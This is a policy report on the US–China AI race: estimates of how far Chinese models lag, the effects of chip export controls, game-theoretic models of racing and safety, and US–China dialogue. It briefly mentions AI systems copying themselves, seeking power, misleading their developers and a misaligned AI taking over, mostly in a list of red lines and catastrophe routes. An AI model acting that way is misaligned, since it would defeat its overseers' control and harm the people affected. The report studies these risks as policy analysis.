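The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Their lag behind closed American models is therefore a common stand-in for China's lag as a whole. Estimates for 2026 differ widely:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of 93 days on 3 December, using an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier.
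- Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found a lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

Raschka's figure depends partly on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew after that only because time passed. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth overall on 26 October, three points behind the best American model. The lag on that date was about 55 days. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

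CAISI measured a longer lag largely because it used different tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own tests before seeing any results, and two of them weren't public. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but on PortBench, a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Labs tuning their models to well-known tests would produce this pattern, as would test questions leaking into the training data.

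CAISI's method also translates such a lag into success rates. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and fits them so that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

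Gaps in raw scores can look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model on the LiveBench test was 3% behind the best American one after DeepSeek's September release, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (凤凰网, 2026). But only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese, and a 3% gap is hard to interpret because the last few points on a test may be much harder to gain than the first.

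Overall scores can also hide large gaps in particular skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when Moonshot released it. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. But 박 reported that by October a DeepSeek model ranked second overall in a different cybersecurity evaluation.

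On most of these measures, Chinese models are closer to American ones than their compute would suggest. McGuire estimates that the compute used to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold a year. American cloud companies hold about six times as much compute as ChinaTalk's total for China. If training runs differed by the same factor and compute were all that mattered, Chinese models would be about fifteen months behind. The calculation is crude because a country can concentrate its compute in a few labs, but even CAISI's estimate of the lag is only about half as long.

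Copying may be part of the explanation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A lab can extract capabilities by training its own model on another model's answers, which takes far less compute than developing them independently. If the committee is right, the lag in months is a poor measure of how well Chinese labs could do without American models to learn from.

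### China without the controls

None of these measurements shows what the controls changed, because nobody can observe a China that had free access to American chips. Without the controls, a three-month lag might have been zero. Or Chinese companies might have kept buying from Nvidia, put less effort into efficiency, and ended up about as far behind.

Scenario calculations are the nearest substitute. McGuire estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations paper that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would acquire more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. If four big Chinese companies split those chips equally and each put its share in one place, each would have a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest operating in December 2025.

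Three million H200s may be a low estimate of what China would buy without controls. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began. If it bought 20% of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would gain about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in one year, while ChinaTalk puts its current total at 2.7 million. But Chinese cloud companies spend only about a seventh as much on AI data centres as their American rivals, and the controls may not be the only reason, since Chan also cited scarcer capital in testimony. Chinese companies might therefore have bought much less than 20%, though even 10% would have nearly doubled China's compute.

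In 2019 Huawei designed what McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip in the world on paper, and TSMC made it. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. By McGuire's account, Huawei then made no more AI chips until 2024, and the new ones were substantially worse than Nvidia's. This is strong evidence that losing foreign factories hurt Huawei. But because the cutoff came before the 2022 ban on selling Nvidia chips to China, we can learn little from it about that ban's effects.

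Access to chips isn't the only thing that determines how far behind a model is. American developers of open-weight models face no export controls, but the best of their models, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, according to Raschka. That is almost twice Kimi's lag.

If the controls worked, Chinese developers should be short of compute. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper in December 2025. This is good evidence because companies have little reason to advertise a weakness to their investors, although one that wants the controls lifted might exaggerate. Postponed training runs would be better evidence, but companies seldom announce them. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres are also evidence, because they provide compute that China might otherwise have bought directly and probably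 more cheaply. Sanders, an expert interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, argues that even with today's level of smuggling, the controls impose "a large differential cost" on Chinese AI.

If the controls backfired, China should be replacing American chips faster than it would have without them. Its government set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in 2024, but it had already set up funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Some of the growth may be a response to the controls, but the drive for self-sufficiency began before them.

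More efficient Chinese methods would also be a sign that the controls backfired. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The scarcity of chips probably encouraged some of this efficiency. But Chinese labs publish many of their methods, and American labs can use them with more chips, so greater efficiency may not narrow the gap.

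### The dispute between McGuire and ITIF

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the industry's case. It argues that chip companies need worldwide sales to pay for research on the next generation of chips, and that cutting them off from China costs them that money and gives Chinese rivals a protected market. Castro (2026), *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, is a newer version of the argument by ITIF's president. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since ITIF's supporters include corporations and McGuire helped design the policy he is defending.

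ITIF and McGuire disagree on several facts. ITIF wrote in May 2025 that analysts expected the Ascend 910C to match the H100 at 60–70% of the cost, and that SMIC was reportedly close to making 5-nanometre chips. McGuire says that SMIC is stuck at 7 nanometres and cites DeepSeek's finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. ITIF also says Huawei was producing the 910B in mainland China by 2022, while McGuire says Huawei made no AI chips until 2024. The evidence since then, above all the weak performance of the 950PR, mostly favours McGuire on hardware. McGuire's explanation for the optimistic claims is that American chipmakers had a reason to exaggerate how good China's chips were once Washington began allowing sales of chips only slightly better than China's own.

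The record on models gives McGuire less support. He warned that H200 sales would help Chinese labs close the gap with American models, but the gap on LiveBench narrowed sharply during 2026, while few if any H200s reached China. Greater compute scarcity hasn't yet produced a clearly longer lag in public models. Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were about two to six months behind at launch, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was near the low end of that range.

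The cost to American companies depends on demand outside China. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the 2025 restrictions on the H20. McGuire replies that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. As long as that is true, it can sell other customers most of the chips it would have sent to China, and losing the Chinese market does little harm to its research budget. If demand fell, ITIF's argument would be much stronger.

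Much of the remaining disagreement is about time. McGuire's forecasts run to the late 2020s, when China will still be short of chips on almost any assumption. ITIF is more concerned with who will supply the world's digital infrastructure in a decade. Both could be right if the controls hold China back for several years but then leave it with a stronger chip industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* accepts that the controls won't work forever and says they were meant to prolong the American advantage during a critical period.

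The two sides largely agree on chipmaking tools. ITIF wants to keep the restrictions on the most advanced machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." SMIC's difficulties therefore support a policy both sides favour, but they don't show that Washington was right to ban the sale of finished chips as well. The case for that ban is that it denies China compute it would otherwise have bought, and this case weakens as Huawei improves. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, its first chip better than the H200, in the last quarter of 2027. If Huawei ships millions of them on time, ITIF's warnings about substitution will look much stronger than they do now.

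## How a larger lead changes the risk of catastrophe

The safety argument for chip controls is that a developer far ahead of its rivals can stop to test a model, or delay releasing it, and still finish first, which a developer with a rival just behind it cannot do. This assumes that caution slows development, which most writers on the subject accept. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety.

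Researchers have modeled the argument mathematically since 2013. In most of their models, a longer lead can make a race safer. But hostility between the racers can cancel the gain, and a rival who is losing may take bigger risks than one who is tied.

### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

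A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins and the follower expects s(1 − e). So the follower cuts corners and overtakes when

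s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that.

Take a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5. The leader can afford safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Different policies would change this as follows:

- Export controls raise the lead to 0.3 and leave enmity alone. Safety rises to 0.6.
- Export controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.75. Safety stays at 0.4.
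- Dialogue lowers enmity to 0.4 and leaves the lead at 0.2. Safety rises to 0.5.
- Controls raise the lead to 0.3 while dialogue lowers enmity to 0.4. Safety rises to 0.75.

A policy that raises both the lead and enmity helps only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. Beyond a certain point, a longer lead doesn't reduce the risk any further. With enmity at 0.5, for example, a leader who is ahead by 0.5 can already choose complete safety.

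These numbers show the direction of each effect but are a poor guide to its size, because nobody knows how to convert a lag of three to eight months, or a sixfold advantage in compute, into units of Δ. A lead of 0.2 equals the head start a team would gain by dropping a fifth of all possible precautions. The American lead is already ample if making AGI safe takes an extra month of work, but if it takes five years, a few more months from export controls will hardly matter.

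### What the racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether it helps for teams to know how capable they and their rivals are. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that ability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
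|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in this model, because a team that can't tell where it stands has less reason to gamble. Full knowledge is dangerous when two teams turn out to be close, since the leader must then cut corners to stay in front. Extra teams nearly always add danger. (The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With more teams, it is then less likely that the winner is a weak team that took a gamble.)

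This is an uncomfortable result for China specialists, since much of their work consists of finding out how capable the other side is. But it depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a team with score k₁ beats a team with score k₂ with probability

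exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small advantage counts. If one team's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 73% of the time when m is 5 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners slightly then makes winning much more likely. Racers who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and cut fewer corners, or that they are close and cut more. When luck matters enough, the first effect is larger, and the race is safer if capabilities are public than if they are private. In the main example, the switch comes at an m of about 6.

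Cold War history suggests that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. A better estimate of Soviet production would probably have slowed that build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, correctly showed Washington that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that he had been content to leave slow.

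Estimates of Chinese AI could also either calm or alarm American planners. The finding that Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia ought to reassure them, while the finding that a Chinese model is three months behind the best American one may worry them. Both findings can be accurate, so which one a specialist shows officials may matter more than how precise either is.

### Followers who gamble

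In the basic model, the leader can always choose a safety level that gives the follower no reason to cut corners on safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that some followers will gamble anyway. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

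If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is unlikely to work, the laggard waits, so a wide gap is safer than a tie. But if enmity is high and the laggard's technology might well work, the laggard deploys it early because it would otherwise probably lose, which makes a gap more dangerous than a tie. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

So the risk of catastrophe may be highest when a hostile rival is behind but still capable. China's labs seem closer to that position than to being hopelessly behind, given how close their public models are to American ones. Nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing on the model's scale, so we don't know whether it is high enough for the result to apply. The paper warns against reading its results as advice to widen or narrow the gap, and suggests that reducing enmity may be a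 better policy. In its model, changing the gap can increase the risk, but lowering enmity never does.

Safety research can backfire in this model as well. In one low-enmity example, the states hold back when each deployment of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If a modest safety improvement brings that chance below about 17%, both states consider the technology safe enough to deploy at every stage, and the total risk goes up. Larger improvements do reduce the total risk.

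### Models in which states can stop

More recent work gives states the option of pausing. It mostly concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries no risk. The variable C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be.

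In one of their cases, losing is worth nothing and both states are fairly sure that ASI is possible. Their formulas then imply the following:

- If the two are equally capable, each is willing to pause alongside the other once C is above about 1.6.
- If one is ahead by 0.2, it would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. It will pause whatever the laggard does once C is above about 1.4.
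- The laggard will join that pause only once C is above about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of winning.

Suppose both think that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as victory would be good, so C = 2. Equal rivals could settle on a mutual pause, which carries no risk in this model, or could fail to trust each other and race, which carries a 15% risk. With a lead of 0.2, neither happens. The leader pauses, the laggard races and wins 38% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6%. Here the lead protects against the worst outcome and also rules out the best one. (In reality a pause wouldn't remove all the risk, so the best outcome is less good than it looks.)

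Researchers have also modeled whether two states could ever prefer a mutual pause. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only while the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived disadvantages of moving fast. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how advocates of racing often describe AI, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Once the perceived disadvantages of moving fast are larger than the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable.

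*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates how high the chance of losing control of AI must be before neither side wants to build it alone. The threshold is 50% if losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, 10% if it would be nine times as bad, and 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because the comparison is between building alone and nobody building.

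How bad it would be to lose the race matters once a state doubts that its rival will hold back. Using the same payoffs, suppose that the chance of losing control is 20% and that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing the race is three times as bad, that threshold rises to 62%. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore means a state needs more trust in its rival before it pauses.

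Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, so the harm cancels out when each state decides whether to deploy. States then deploy even when they expect a net loss, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", and the prospect of a larger catastrophe doesn't deter them. Tan attributes the difference from Abraham and colleagues' findings to timing, since they model a choice made before the race begins and Tan models a race already under way.

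Another reason for the difference is that the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision only if the state's own restraint does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. In the basic model restraint does help, because a follower that holds back leaves a more careful team in the lead. If the United States were ahead and really were careful, and Beijing believed it, the harm would no longer cancel out of Beijing's decision. Tan's result is therefore most worrying when neither side is careful.

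One of Tan's remedies is for the winner to commit in advance to sharing the prize, which corresponds to lower enmity in the basic model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a similar bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is in a middle range. Export controls could push the gap into that range or out of it.

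### Would the United States spend its lead on safety?

The leader in the basic model uses its whole lead for precautions, because extra speed doesn't help a team that is already certain to win. Real developers have other reasons to hurry, including profit, military demand and the good the technology might do.

There is still a reasonable case that a lead would help. It gives developers time to test a model before they build the next one. Some safety research may also need very capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so a leader could build a strong model and then spend several months learning to control it. And if all the most advanced developers are American, the US government can set rules for them without first reaching an agreement with Beijing.

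In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much AI safety rules would reduce America's lead. The proposals he considered, mainly state bills in California and New York, would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He put the cost of testing at about $25 million for a company that might spend $25–75 billion training its next model. People at AI labs told him that delay and added complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and chip location checks. At a total of 2%, a developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one about 9.8 times as large.

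If the compute used for leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, as McGuire estimates, the 2% equals only about five days' growth. Alexander compares this with advanced chip sales to China, which he says could cut a tenfold or larger American advantage in compute to about twofold. He points out that some of the people who most loudly oppose safety rules on competitive grounds support those sales.

The estimate is rough but plausible for the rules he considered. However, it gives little support to the argument that safety requires a lead, because a country could accept a five-day delay even with almost no lead. A lead matters for precautions that cause long delays. If a lab held back a model for six months because nobody could show that it was controllable, the delay would use up most or all of the gap that testers have measured between American and Chinese models.

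A bigger problem is that several companies share the American lead. When more than two teams race, Δ in the basic model is the gap between the best team and the second best. The closest competitor of a leading American lab is usually another American lab, and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the labs change places on the leaderboards every month. Export controls on China do not widen the gap between American labs. They would make the leading lab more careful only if the US government also required that lab's American competitors to slow down, or if the labs agreed to slow down themselves.

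So far the federal government has mostly favoured speed over caution. Trump rescinded Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety, and his administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Industry lobbyists cited the race with China when arguing for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. This suggests that a longer lead won't automatically lead to more caution. It doesn't prove that a lead is useless for safety, since the same officials might have been even less cautious if China had been level with the US.

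The first atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, because the project did not slow down once the rival that had justified the hurry was defeated. American scientists started work on the bomb largely because they feared a German one, and the physicist Edward Teller worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested the bomb in July. The decision to test wasn't simply reckless, since calculations had by then shown that ignition was very unlikely, and the war with Japan was still going on.

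A lead may also disappear before anyone can use it. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. An American lab that races ahead can therefore speed up its Chinese rivals. Leads in hardware last longer, because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The lead in the most advanced lithography machines, for example, has lasted for decades. If the aim is a lead long enough to use for safety work, this is a point in favour of controls on chips and tools over faster development at home.

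### A lead large enough to dominate

So far, this report has treated a lead as a source of slack. Many advocates of racing instead want a decisive strategic advantage, which changes the risks.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the main premises of the case for racing but argued that they count against racing. If ASI improved a country's military only gradually, other countries could keep pace. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

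Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to raise the risk of war. A country that believes its rival is about to gain the power to disable its nuclear weapons has a reason to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first. The two authors think this could be avoided if the threatened country did not realise what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if the threatened country thought it could still win. A very large lead removes the third possibility, and the size of modern data centres probably rules out secrecy. So if Washington had a lead long enough to take its time over safety, Beijing might conclude that it had already lost.

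The historical evidence on arms races and war is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research finding that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not. China might also doubt that AI could disarm it, because many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks and so are hard to disable by hacking.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, listed five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A longer American lead would affect each of them differently:

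- A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, takes over. A lead helps if the leader spends it on safety.
- Whoever controls AGI uses it to dominate everyone else. A lead changes who that is likely to be.
- A country goes to war to stop its rival from reaching AGI. A large lead probably makes this more likely.
- Rapid changes disrupt one part of society after another until something essential collapses. A lead helps only if the leader slows down.
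- People gradually hand over power to AI systems because each of them has to keep up with competitors. Competition inside the leading country could cause this even if it had no foreign rivals.

The authors conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They doubt that being first to AGI would bring complete domination, and they argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. They allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

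They define racing as avoiding anything that would slow a country's own AI development while also trying to slow down its rivals. Export controls do only the second. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that seeking a general technological advantage need not include a race to ASI. A safety-motivated analyst can consistently favour both export controls on China and strict rules for American labs, and much of the argument against racing doesn't apply to that position. The parts that still apply concern how China might react, since Beijing may not believe that the lead is for safety.

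### Misaligned AI compared with a Chinese win

How much extra risk of disaster it would be worth taking to stop China from winning depends mainly on how bad a Chinese win would be. A simple illustration shows how strongly. Value a safe American win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe Chinese win at v. If p is the chance that the United States wins and S is the chance that the winner's AI is safe, the expected value is

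S × (p + (1 − p)v).

Suppose that racing raises the American chance of winning from 60% to 90%. If v is 0.5, the bracket rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so racing is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a safe outcome by less than about 16%. If that chance was 80% without racing, for example, it must stay above about 67%. If v is 0.9, the bracket rises only from 0.96 to 0.99, and racing is worthwhile only if the reduction is less than about 3%.

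The next table gives the largest reduction worth accepting at other values. Its last column is for a case where the United States would probably win anyway.

| Value of a safe Chinese win | Racing raises the American chance from 60% to 90% | Racing raises it from 80% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as a disaster) | 33% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 1.5% |

The illustration leaves out a lot, including the chance that nobody wins outright and the chance of war during the race. But it shows why two people who agree on the facts about chips and models can disagree about whether to race. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction can accept a large increase in the risk of losing control to prevent it, while someone who thinks it would be unpleasant but survivable can accept hardly any.

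The case for a low v is that an authoritarian government with a decisive strategic advantage could make its rule permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual fear as the spread of human rights abuses, an end to free elections, and totalitarian control that nobody could ever overthrow. If such rule would last for centuries, it is reasonable to count it as a catastrophe too. Alexander writes that people who take superintelligence seriously are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it.

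The case for a high v is that people would survive, along with many of their values. One commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that most humans in charge of a superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long run, though their political enemies might suffer badly at first. That is an optimistic guess about people with unlimited power. Still, a government has some use for the people it rules, which may not be true of a misaligned AI.

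An American win may also be worth less than 1. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled ASI in the United States would have more power than democratic checks could contain, especially after a rushed and secret project. If a safe American win is worth 0.8 and a safe Chinese win is worth 0.5, the largest reduction worth accepting in the first case falls from 16% to about 12%.

China specialists can't say how likely an AI is to be misaligned, but they can help estimate the other numbers. v depends on what Beijing would do with AGI, and the American chance of winning without a race depends on whether Beijing is trying to build it. If Chan is right that AGI is mostly not an overriding goal for China's leaders, the last column of the table is probably closer to the truth, and racing justifies about half as much added risk.

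Chinese officials can make the same calculation, and will take fewer risks to prevent an American win if they expect to live tolerably well after it. Some American advocates have given them little reason to expect that. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and described the hoped-for result as an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

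## How dialogue is supposed to reduce risk, and what it has produced

Dialogue is supposed to reduce risk in four steps. American and Chinese experts agree on which dangers matter and what to call them. They brief officials at home. Officials then adopt some of the experts' language or set up a channel for warnings. In a crisis, somebody uses the channel. The two governments reached the third step in September 2026, when they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. They haven't said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer a call.

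In the race models, dialogue could lower enmity and correct a mistaken belief that the other side is taking no precautions. Export controls can't do either. In Stafford and colleagues' model, lowering enmity never increased the risk.

### Expert meetings

R. David Edelman, a former White House official, has spent seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks as concerns the United States and China share. Brookings and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, led by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In a joint 2020 *Noema* essay, Allen and Fu described discussions of whether some targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. The participants have also worked on a shared glossary.

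A glossary matters because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who hears a proposal for talks on AI *anquan* may think of accidents, while the Chinese speaker may also mean foreign attacks or political content online. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI's security risks partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party. A China specialist can catch such misunderstandings before they get into an official text.

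The International Dialogues on AI Safety mainly bring together senior scientists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. The group first met in England in October 2023, then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai over the next two years. Its Beijing statement proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

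Other organisations work mostly through research. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, publishes reports in English on Chinese safety research and policy. In 2025 it wrote a risk management framework for advanced models with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Chinese developers can use even if the governments reach no agreement. In Washington, the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative studies China's AI sector through Chinese-language sources and fieldwork.

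This first step can fail because of who attends. Scientists who accept an invitation to discuss catastrophic risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, so a joint statement may be weak evidence of what Chinese lab directors or generals think. Chinese participants may also need permission to attend, and those close enough to the government to be influential may be the least free to speak. A specialist who knows the institutions can judge whether someone is giving a personal view, testing an official idea or repeating a set position.

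### From experts to officials

The evidence that these meetings influence governments is mostly circumstantial. In a 2024 article for Carnegie, Matt Sheehan, who now co-directs its China AI Initiative, argued that concern about severe AI risks had spread from Chinese scientists to the Party leadership. That July, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Yao is a plausible link between the meetings and the leadership, since he had signed the red lines in March and Xi Jinping publicly praised his work in June. But a scientist as eminent as Yao could have reached the leadership without meeting Bengio or Russell.

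The best American evidence is similar. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent set out his plans for the AI dialogue in remarks to NCUSCR, which runs its own track-two talks. This shows that officials and dialogue organisations are in touch, but not which group got ideas from the other.

The clearest sign of a connection is in 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It draws on conversations with core track-two participants, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator, among others. A source connected to the Chinese negotiators said time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests three topics:

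- how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens if it doesn't
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

Bessent also mentioned the incident channel, but the rest of his list was different. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

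This step is also vulnerable to staff turnover. Officials who have learned the subject from years of briefings can all leave at once, as many did when the Trump administration closed the National Security Council's technology directorate. The experts then have to start again with new officials who may not want to hear from them.

### The official talks

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the chip controls, led the American delegation together with Seth Center of the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

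In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China to match it. The Lima statement therefore looks more like China accepting an existing American position than a new idea from an expert meeting. Track-two talks may still have made that position easier for China to accept.

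Accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 conflict. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up shared guardrails. The Next Web found that they had not agreed on the record what any guardrails would cover, and that the visit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. According to Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), they did agree to set up an official dialogue on AI.

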